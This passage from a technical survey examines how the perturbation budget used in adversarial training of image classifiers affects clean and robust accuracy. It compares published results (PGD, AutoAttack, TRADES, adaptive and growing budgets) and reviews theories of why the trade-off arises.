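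Absolute accuracy depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained the same wide architecture at 8/255 and measured 50.8% robust accuracy against a mixture of AutoAttack and another strong attack. Hou and Liu's network scored 37.5% under AutoAttack. Both groups trained for 200 epochs with batches of 128 and cut the learning rate at the same points, but Gowal and colleagues used 25 times as much weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and kept the saved version that did best on held-out images. The 13-point gap is more than twice the AutoAttack gain that Hou and Liu got from raising the wide network's budget from 4/255 to 8/255. Hou and Liu's tables are therefore better evidence about the shape of the trade-off than about its exact rates.

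The trade-off gets much worse above 8/255. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a narrower WideResNet at 8/255 and 16/255. The larger budget cut clean accuracy from 85.1% to 68.9%. It raised accuracy at a test budget of 16/255 from 12.3% to 22.7%, but accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.5% to 46.1%. At a training budget of 24/255, the network scored about 10% on everything, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Large budgets also reduce clean accuracy in single-step training. For one FGSM variant, Teymourian and colleagues report clean accuracy of 87.4% at 4/255 and 61.2% at 16/255.

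### Whether training and test budgets should match

Hou and Liu conclude that training at the test budget nearly always gives the best accuracy at that budget. Their PGD results mostly support this, but some of the margins are tiny. On ResNet-18, the exception is at a test budget of 4/255, where training at 8/255 is 0.2 points more accurate. On the wider network, matched training is best at every test budget, but at 2/255 its lead over training at 4/255 is 81.91% to 81.90%, or one of the 10,000 test images. At 1/255, its lead over training at 2/255 is five images. The table has no error bars, and differences this small could easily reverse with another random seed.

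The exceptions are larger under AutoAttack. At a test budget of 2/255, the wider network scores 79.1% when trained at 4/255 and 77.5% when trained at 2/255. At a test budget of 4/255, ResNet-18 scores 0.9 points higher when trained at 8/255 than when trained at 4/255.

Training below the test budget reduces robust accuracy more than training above it. Under PGD, these two networks lose between 2.5 and 6.5 points when trained at half the test budget, but at most 1.0 when trained at twice the test budget. Under AutoAttack, the losses are 3.7 to 6.0 points and at most 2.2, respectively. Someone who cares only about attacked inputs and is unsure of the attacker's budget should therefore choose a larger training budget.

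An older table shows the same asymmetry under L2, and also where it ends. In 2019 MadryLab published results for the networks that come with its *robustness* package. It used the settings of ordinary training without tuning them, and expected that tuning would add a few points. These are its ResNet-50 results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

| L2 training budget | Clean | Tested at 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
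|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.25%** | 8.66% | 0.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 81.21% | 62.30% | 21.18% | 0.58% |
| 0.5 | 90.83% | **82.34%** | **70.17%** | 40.47% | 5.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 75.53% | 68.63% | **52.72%** | **18.59%** |

Doubling the training budget from 0.25 to 0.5 raises accuracy even at a test budget of 0.25, and lowers clean accuracy by only 1.9 points. Doubling it again to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by a further 9.2 points and also lowers accuracy at a test budget of 0.5.

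MadryLab compared ImageNet models trained with L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. At a test budget of 4/255, the two models had nearly the same robust accuracy (33.6% and 33.1%), but the model trained at 4/255 had much higher clean accuracy (62.4% versus 47.9%). At a test budget of 8/255, the model trained at 8/255 had higher robust accuracy (19.6% versus 13.1%), but this 6.5-point gain came with a 14.5-point loss in clean accuracy.

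Training with a slightly larger budget than the test budget can improve robustness. Gowal and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 while still testing at 8/255, and robust accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% and 51.8%. Clean accuracy fell by one to three points. The robustness gain is probably real, because ten repetitions at 8/255 varied by about 0.2 points, although for each larger budget they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on held-out images. When they added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data, the gain shrank to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

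Training at the test budget is a sensible default, but it isn't always the best choice. When two training budgets give nearly the same robust accuracy at the test budget, the one with higher clean accuracy is the better choice.

### A worked choice when only some inputs are attacked

Suppose an attacker alters a share p of the inputs, always with a budget of 8/255, and leaves the rest alone. A network's expected accuracy is then

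$$A(p) = (1-p)\times\text{clean accuracy} + p\times\text{robust accuracy at }8/255$$

With p = 0.3, the ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 gets 0.7 × 88.51 + 0.3 × 36.57 = 72.9%. Training at 8/255 gives 71.8%, and ordinary training gives 66.6%.

Two budgets tie when the clean accuracy lost by moving to the larger one, weighted by 1 − p, equals the robust accuracy gained, weighted by p. If the larger budget loses C points of clean accuracy and gains R points of robust accuracy, the tie is at

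$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+R}$$

For the step from 4/255 to 8/255 on ResNet-18, this is 4.44 / (4.44 + 6.53), or about 0.40. The same calculation on all of Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results gives the range of p in which each training budget is best:

| Network and test attack | No adversarial training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | below 0.09 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.19–0.25 | 0.25–0.40 | above 0.40 |
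| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | below 0.18 | never | 0.18–0.23 | 0.23–0.50 | above 0.50 |
| WideResNet, PGD-20 | below 0.05 | 0.05–0.09 | 0.09–0.17 | 0.17–0.46 | above 0.46 |
| WideResNet, AutoAttack | below 0.09 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.17–0.43 | above 0.43 |

The AutoAttack rows are the safer guide because AutoAttack is the stronger test. Under AutoAttack, training at 1/255 is never the best choice for ResNet-18 and almost never for the wider network. The usual 8/255 is best only if an attacker alters roughly half of all inputs. Near the values of p where the best budget changes, the choice makes little difference. For example, for ResNet-18 under PGD at p = 0.22, training at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 gives expected accuracies within 0.3 points of one another.

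The calculation rests on several assumptions. The attacker knows the network's weights, uses the whole budget, and picks images that resemble the test set. The share p stays the same whatever the defence, although real attackers might give up on a robust network or concentrate on a weak one. All errors also cost the same, and this assumption is the easiest to relax. If a mistake on an attacked input does c times the damage of a mistake on a clean one, p needs replacing with

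$$\frac{cp}{1-p+cp}$$

With c = 10, the ResNet-18 PGD figures favour training at 8/255 once p exceeds about 0.06.

The best training budget also depends on the attacker's budget. Against attacks at 4/255, training at 4/255 is best on ResNet-18 from p = 0.39 to p = 0.96, and training at 8/255 is best only above that. Training at a larger budget than the attacker's has little effect on accuracy on attacked inputs, but it lowers accuracy on the clean inputs that usually accompany them.

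When the attacker's budget is unknown, one can average accuracy over a range of test budgets. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, call this average expected robustness. It is the area under the curve of accuracy against test budget, divided by the width of the range:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

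*Blind Adversarial Training* (Xie, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed essentially the same measure under another name. Both versions give equal weight to every test budget from zero to the maximum, and a different weighting can change the ranking. Joining the five PGD results for ResNet-18 with straight lines gives an area of 64.9% for training at 8/255 and 64.5% for training at 4/255. Hou and Liu's plain average of the five results reverses the order, with 69.8% for 8/255 and 70.6% for 4/255, because three of their five test budgets are at or below 2/255. An average of this kind also gives almost no weight to unaltered inputs, so a service that receives mostly clean inputs still needs the calculation with p.

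### A different budget for each image

A single budget applies equally to all training images, although some lie much closer to another class than others. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) gave each image its own budget and adjusted it during training. In each epoch, their algorithm attacks the image at 1.9/255 above its current budget and raises the budget if the network still classifies the image correctly. Otherwise, it attacks again at the current budget, which it keeps if the classification is correct and lowers if not. Each adjustment moves the budget only a tenth of the way to its target value, which smooths out fluctuations. Images that the network misclassifies even without an attack are used in training unaltered.

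Training starts with a few epochs at a budget of 8/255 for every image, because a freshly initialised network fails every attack and the budgets would otherwise collapse. The budgets settled at about 11/255 on average, above the usual 8/255.

On ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 from 42.4% to 41.2%. In Hou and Liu's table, halving the fixed budget gives a similar gain in clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 6.5 points. These two results come from different training recipes, but Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and their adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of the fixed-budget ones.

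The results on a wider network are more mixed. Clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.3% (another table in the paper gives 90.7%) and accuracy under PGD rose by 1.7 points, but accuracy under perturbations computed on a separately trained copy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%. Without the initial epochs at 8/255, clean accuracy reached 92.6%, but accuracy under PGD fell to 41.1%, below the 44.8% of fixed-budget training.

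On ImageNet the method gave up a lot of robustness at the largest test budget. These are the results for ResNet-50 against the easier kind of attack, aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | **44.71%** | **35.82%** |
| Set per image | **62.71%** | **61.52%** | **54.63%** | 39.90% | 22.72% |

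A smaller fixed budget would probably shift accuracy in the same direction. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues compared individual budgets only with a fixed budget of 16/255, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from setting budgets individually and how much comes from lowering them.

Ding and colleagues also arrived at individual budgets, but they started from an image's margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. They proved that a training step at a budget below the margin raises a lower bound on the margin. At a budget above the margin, the step raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not grow. They then looked for this problem in a CIFAR-10 network trained at a large L2 budget of 2.5, and found that the network had in effect stopped improving on hard images while it kept improving on easy ones. At the end of training,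 37.8% of 500 sampled training images still had margins below 0.05, while other images had margins well above the budget.

Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, using PGD followed by repeated halving of the interval in which that size must lie. It trains on the image altered by that amount and ignores images whose margin already exceeds a cap. In the L2 experiment, this left 20.4% of the sample with margins below 0.05. The next table gives results under L∞, where an image counts as robust only if it survives repeated PGD attacks on the network and many perturbations computed on other networks:

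| Training | Clean | Tested at 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% |
| Fixed at 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% |
| Growing to 8/255 | 85.63% | 67.96% | 46.19% | 26.19% | 12.22% |
| Growing to 16/255 | 70.68% | 59.43% | 47.00% | 33.64% | 21.72% |
| Growing to 24/255 | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 32.10% | 23.76% |
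| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% |

With a cap of 32/255, MMA training has about the same accuracy as training with a fixed budget of 8/255, both on clean images and at a test budget of 8/255. It is 2.9 points less accurate at a test budget of 4/255 and 6.6 points more accurate at 16/255. Its main practical advantage is that a badly chosen setting does less harm. Raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points, whereas raising a fixed budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16.3. A published network trained with TRADES, a loss that explicitly weighs clean accuracy against robust accuracy, did better on average over clean images and eight test budgets, with 30.5% against 29.4% for MMA training.

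*MMA Training* reports that a version without an added clean-image loss scored 53.7% at 8/255 under direct PGD and 46.3% when the test also included attacks computed on other networks. Balaji and colleagues reported results for direct and transferred attacks separately, so their combined figure would be somewhat lower than either.

Xie and colleagues tried to train without a preset budget. Their method uses DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small L2 perturbation just large enough to cause misclassification. The method shortens any perturbation longer than the current average to that average, then multiplies all of them by 0.9. Someone still has to choose the 0.9 factor, though it matters less than ε.

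### Budgets that grow during training

The theory about margins suggests starting with a small budget and raising it, since margins are small early in training. Ding and colleagues raised the budget linearly from zero over 50 epochs. This let a network learn at 24/255, where training with a fixed budget had failed completely. But its accuracy against attacks of that size was 9.7%, no better than guessing, and against attacks of 8/255 it did worse than a network trained at 8/255. At more typical target budgets, the schedule made little difference.

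Other experiments on CIFAR-10 also found little benefit from raising the budget gradually during training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports only a limited effect from raising it to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) tried linear and exponential schedules, and the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

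Schedules are more useful on MNIST, where budgets are much larger. The large-perturbation method raises ε by 0.01 per epoch and stops when the training loss jumps. In *MMA Training*, training failed with a fixed budget of 0.45 but succeeded with a growing one, and individual budgets gave no further improvement. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) compared growing the budget to 0.4 with growing the learning rate. Training with a growing learning rate sometimes did well and sometimes failed to converge.

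Some methods both change the budget during training and vary it between images. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) trains at 4/255 until the 80th epoch to protect clean accuracy, then assigns budgets to individual images.

Raising the budget during training helps most in fine-tuning, where training starts from a network that has already learned to recognise images. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned six such networks, none of them robust, on each of five specialised datasets. With a fixed budget, the networks often failed to adapt. Swin, for example, reached only 7.7% clean accuracy at telling aircraft models apart when they trained it at 4/255 throughout. In another run, they used no attack for the first 12 epochs, raised the budget linearly to 4/255 by epoch 37, and held it there until epoch 50. Clean accuracy reached 73.8%, and robust accuracy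 rose from 4.8% to 32.0%.

At 8/255, gradually raising the training budget gave higher robust accuracy than a fixed budget in 28 of the 30 combinations of network and dataset. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30, although the gradual schedule still had higher clean accuracy and expected robustness in all of them. The rise needs to be gradual because when the budget jumped straight from zero to its full value, accuracy usually collapsed and did not recover.

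A growing budget can reduce robustness when the starting network is already robust. In the worst case at 4/255, again on aircraft, it raised clean accuracy from 78.3% to 80.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%. A growing budget should be the first choice for fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained network. When training from scratch at 8/255 or below, a fixed budget is simpler and works about as well.

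### Random budgets and the budget as an input

Another way to cover a range of attacks is to draw the training budget at random. In Hou and Liu's experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on uniformly drawn budgets reached 87.6% clean accuracy and 39.2% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Both figures fall between those for fixed training at 4/255 and at 8/255. The robust accuracy is slightly higher than the 37.9% that linear interpolation between the two fixed-budget results gives at the same clean accuracy.

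Random budgets worked less well in fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues found that these budgets often ruined the adaptation except on easy datasets, probably because training included large perturbations from the first epochs.

Hou and Liu's own proposal is a single network that receives ε as an extra input. A small added module converts ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features:

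$$\text{adjusted features} = (1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot\text{features} + B(\varepsilon)$$

Here Γ and B are learned functions of ε, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own scale. The module increases ResNet-18's parameter count by 4.6% and adds almost nothing to the running time. During training, the budget is drawn at random from the five values, with extra weight on zero.

When they set the input to the true test budget, the network scored 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% under PGD at 8/255. No fixed-budget network comes close to both. But a defender rarely knows the attacker's budget, or even whether an input has been altered, and the two figures come from different settings of the input. With the input at zero, accuracy at 8/255 drops to 11.7%. With the input at 8/255, clean accuracy drops to 87.4%. A defender who has to pick one setting gets one of these pairs:

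| ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD-20 at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training at 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| Fixed training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |
| Conditional network, input at 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% | 25.28% |

Under PGD, the conditional network still beats fixed training at 8/255 on both clean and attacked images. Under AutoAttack, it falls 6.0 points behind fixed training at 8/255 and is slightly behind fixed training at 4/255 on both clean and attacked images. On the wider network, the AutoAttack gap at 8/255 is 13.0 points, with 24.5% for the conditional network and 37.5% for fixed training.

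Hou and Liu write that their conditional network matches or surpasses the best fixed-budget network at every test budget under all three attacks. Their AutoAttack results support this only at 1/255. From 2/255 upwards, the conditional network trails the best fixed-budget network on both architectures. On ResNet-18 at 8/255, its accuracy falls by 20 points when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 12 points for fixed training at 8/255. A drop that large suggests gradient masking, in which misleading gradients weaken the attack and make a network look more robust than it is.

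## Why larger budgets lower clean accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training has to lower clean accuracy. Accuracy may fall because the patterns that help most with clean images are also the easiest to disrupt, in which case no training method can recover the loss. If it falls because robust classification is harder to learn, more training images or better methods might recover it.

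### Useful features that small changes can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) constructs a simple data distribution in which clean and robust accuracy provably conflict. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p = 0.95, and d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

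With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. To reach high clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak features, because the strong one is correct only 95% of the time.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so they look like the weak features of the other class. The sign of their average is then correct only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is ±1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

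Tsipras and colleagues proved that at budgets of 2η or more, any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data cannot raise these limits, because the bound holds for every classifier.

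The same example shows how the loss depends on the budget. Below η, an attack weakens the average without reversing it, and the most robust classifier combines both kinds of feature, with more weight on the strong one as the budget grows. Working out the best combination for d = 10,000 gives these accuracies:

| Budget | Weak features only, attacked | Most robust classifier, attacked | Most robust classifier, clean |
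|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.015 | 93.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.0225 | 77.3% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.027 | 61.8% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

As the budget grows, clean accuracy hardly changes at first, then drops by more than four points and levels off. The accuracy of real networks, such as Hou and Liu's, declines more evenly, starting at the smallest budgets. A dataset whose features have many different strengths could produce this smoother decline, because each increase in the budget would make a few more features useless.

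There is also direct evidence that real images contain such features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinarily trained classifier used even pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) isolated the fragile features in medical images. They altered each training image by at most 4/255 so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person these images look unchanged but mislabelled, so a new network trained on them can learn the labels only from the patterns the attack introduced. On unaltered test images with their true labels, the new network reached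 59.2% balanced accuracy (the average over classes) for tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% for a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50%.

Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% on the clean tissue slides, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on slides with blur, noise and other artificial corruptions. The relabelling experiment shows that fragile patterns carry real information about the class, but losing them may not account for the whole drop in clean accuracy, since the adversarially trained network may also have generalised poorly from the patterns it kept.

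### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Some conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is certain if the budget is large enough to turn inputs of one class into inputs of another. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) gives an extreme example in which inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates every ε. A classifier with perfect clean accuracy fails on every attacked input, while one that always gives the same answer is correct half the time, with or without an attack.

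Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real datasets are like this. Two images can be altered into the same image only if their L∞ distance is at most 2ε, so they looked for the closest pairs of images with different labels. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet images into broad classes such as dogs and birds. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images:

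| Dataset | Budget considered | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Budget at which classes could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

These figures exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the classes stay separated until the budget is more than three times the usual 8/255. That limit is above even 24/255, the budget at which fixed-budget training failed completely in *MMA Training*.

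Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate both on clean images and under attacks of size r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the image. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a perturbation of size r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others, so the correct class remains nearest (apart from exact ties).

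This classifier requires the full set of images that could belong to each class. With a finite training set, it can only measure the distance to the nearest training image, which may well have the wrong label. A test image can be far from all training images of other classes and even farther from those of its own class.

Yang and colleagues object that Tsipras and colleagues' example lacks this separation, because normal distributions extend without limit and the classes overlap. But a dataset drawn from that example would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test. With d = 10,000, two inputs from opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one weak feature, while a budget of 0.06 is enough to cause the conflict. Large distances between the available images therefore rule out the simplest explanation, that the usual budgets turn one labelled image into another, but they can't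 rule out fragile features.

The same study also gives more direct evidence of a learning problem. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.5% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images, whereas ordinary training gave 100% and 93.8%. The network was both accurate and robust on its training images, so the failure was in generalising to new ones.

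If poor generalisation lowers clean accuracy, standard remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 43.5% to 43.1%. Robust accuracy was measured with PGD-10, a relatively weak attack, and the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy was still more than eight points below that of an ordinarily trained network.

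### Whether robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes that are normally distributed around opposite points in d dimensions. They chose a noise level at which a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number needed for 99% robust accuracy under L∞ is roughly

$$n \approx c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

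for budgets above a small threshold, where c is a constant. Doubling the budget quadruples the number of examples. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, with only a factor of log d between the two bounds.

A classifier trained on few examples has a lot of random error in its weights, and an attacker who shifts every feature can make these errors add up. Training on more examples averages the errors out.

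Robust classifiers can be much easier to learn when features are nearly binary. Rounding each feature to its nearest extreme removes small perturbations, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding this step on MNIST greatly reduced the number of examples needed. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. But these results mainly explain why robust accuracy is low. In Schmidt and colleagues' normal-distribution example, the same averaging classifier works for both clean and robust accuracy, so there is no reason for clean accuracy to fall.

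Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how clean accuracy can fall even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists and every altered input has the correct label. In a version of their example, the true output is a weighted sum of three features, with weights (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), and training picks the smallest weights that fit it, which are (0, 0, 1).

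Suppose we add the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, to the training set. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. If both variances are 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. The same example can therefore help or hurt, depending on the variances. Once there are enough examples to determine all three weights, the harm disappears.

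Experiments on sample size seem to give conflicting results. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as labelled data increases. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy on small training sets, especially on MNIST, and hurt it on larger ones. Ismalej and colleagues found the same kind of gain in small MNIST networks trained on only 1,000 images.

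A theoretical result by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues summarise, could reconcile these findings. The gap persists even with unlimited data if perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, but for small perturbations it first grows with sample size and then shrinks to zero. The two sets of experiments may have covered different parts of this rise and fall, but they used different norms and budgets, and Min and colleagues tested their prediction only in simulations.

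Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, studied the budget at which adversarial training begins to differ from clean training. In linear regression with d features, n examples and an L2 attack, this threshold is of order √(d/n), the same order as the random error in clean training. A budget well below the threshold changes the learned weights by less than that error. More data lowers the threshold because it reduces the random error, so smaller effects can be detected, but it also brings adversarial training closer to its own best solution.

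Xing and colleagues estimated the L∞ threshold for CIFAR-10 as the budget at which the training loss on attacked images equals an ordinary network's loss on clean test images. Their estimate was about 0.5/255, one sixteenth of the usual budget. The behaviour begins to change at this threshold, but the threshold is little help in predicting how much a larger budget should reduce accuracy.

The best test of the data explanation is to add images. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, using labels from a separately trained network. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.9% and robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4%. If fragile features alone explained the loss of clean accuracy, we would not expect both to rise together. In a regenerated image collection, robust accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200,000 images to 59.1% with 500,000, but was 58.9% with a million,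 probably because the additional images resembled CIFAR-10 less.

Raghunathan and colleagues obtained a similar improvement with robust self-training, which also uses an ordinary network to label additional images and then trains on both their clean and attacked versions. They proved that, in noiseless linear regression, this method never gives a larger clean error than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional images, it reached 91.8% clean accuracy, against 96.4% for a network trained on clean images with the same additional data. Without additional data, the accuracies were 87.3% and 95.2%, so the gap shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

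### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack can push across a decision boundary, so it equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. In Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 results under PGD at 8/255, increasing the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raises natural error by 4.4 percentage points and lowers boundary error by 11.0 points.

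Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$L(f(x),y)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and f(x′) its output for the altered one. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct, and β sets its weight. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β.)

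Increasing β has much the same effect as increasing the budget. With a fixed budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 gave these results under PGD-20:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Robust accuracy gains 4.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost as β rises from 0.1 to 1, but only 0.7 points as β rises from 2 to 5. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

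Mixing clean images into PGD training is another way to change the weight. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) puts these methods on one scale by adding β times the difference between attacked and clean loss to the clean loss. A β of 1 gives PGD training, 0 gives training on clean images alone, and 1/2 gives an equal mix. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues at 8/255, the equal mix had 84.7% clean and 37.6% robust accuracy, compared with 79.6% and 41.9% for training on attacked images alone.

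Budget and weight are still different controls. The budget determines which altered images count, while the weight determines how much errors on them matter. When the attacker's budget is known, changing the weight keeps training focused on that budget. But the slightly larger budgets that Gowal and colleagues tried also bring plain PGD training nearly level with TRADES. The table sets their PGD results beside those for TRADES at the same three budgets, all tested at 8/255:

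| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| PGD, 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| PGD, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 82.93% | 52.80% | 86.86% | 59.21% |
| TRADES, 9.6/255 | 81.85% | 52.50% | 85.79% | 58.64% |

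Without extra images, PGD training at 9.6/255 is within 0.1 points of TRADES at 8/255 on robust accuracy and 0.9 points ahead on clean accuracy. That clean lead is smaller than the 1.2-point standard deviation between repeated runs of the PGD baseline. If the TRADES budget is also tuned, to 8.8/255, TRADES leads by about one point in robust accuracy. With extra images, a larger budget only hurts TRADES. A claim that TRADES beats PGD training, or that any other method improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, therefore needs a comparison in which both budgets are tuned.

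### Is the trade-off inherent?

The explanations are compatible, and each accounts for observations that the others leave open:

| Explanation | Observations it predicts | Observations it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Useful features are fragile | Networks can learn from fragile patterns alone; some loss of clean accuracy remains however much data there is | The 50-point gap between attacked training and test images; the benefit of extra images to both accuracies |
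| Classes are separate, but current methods generalise poorly | High robust accuracy on training images; gains from dropout | Why robust networks generalise worse than ordinary ones |
| There is too little data | The benefit of extra images; adversarial training that helps on some small datasets and hurts on others | Why clean accuracy still trails ordinary training by 4.6 points with ten times as many additional images |

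Recent work has not settled why larger budgets lower clean accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. It mostly uses networks whose output can change no faster than their input, so it can guarantee a minimum robust accuracy without relying on an attack.

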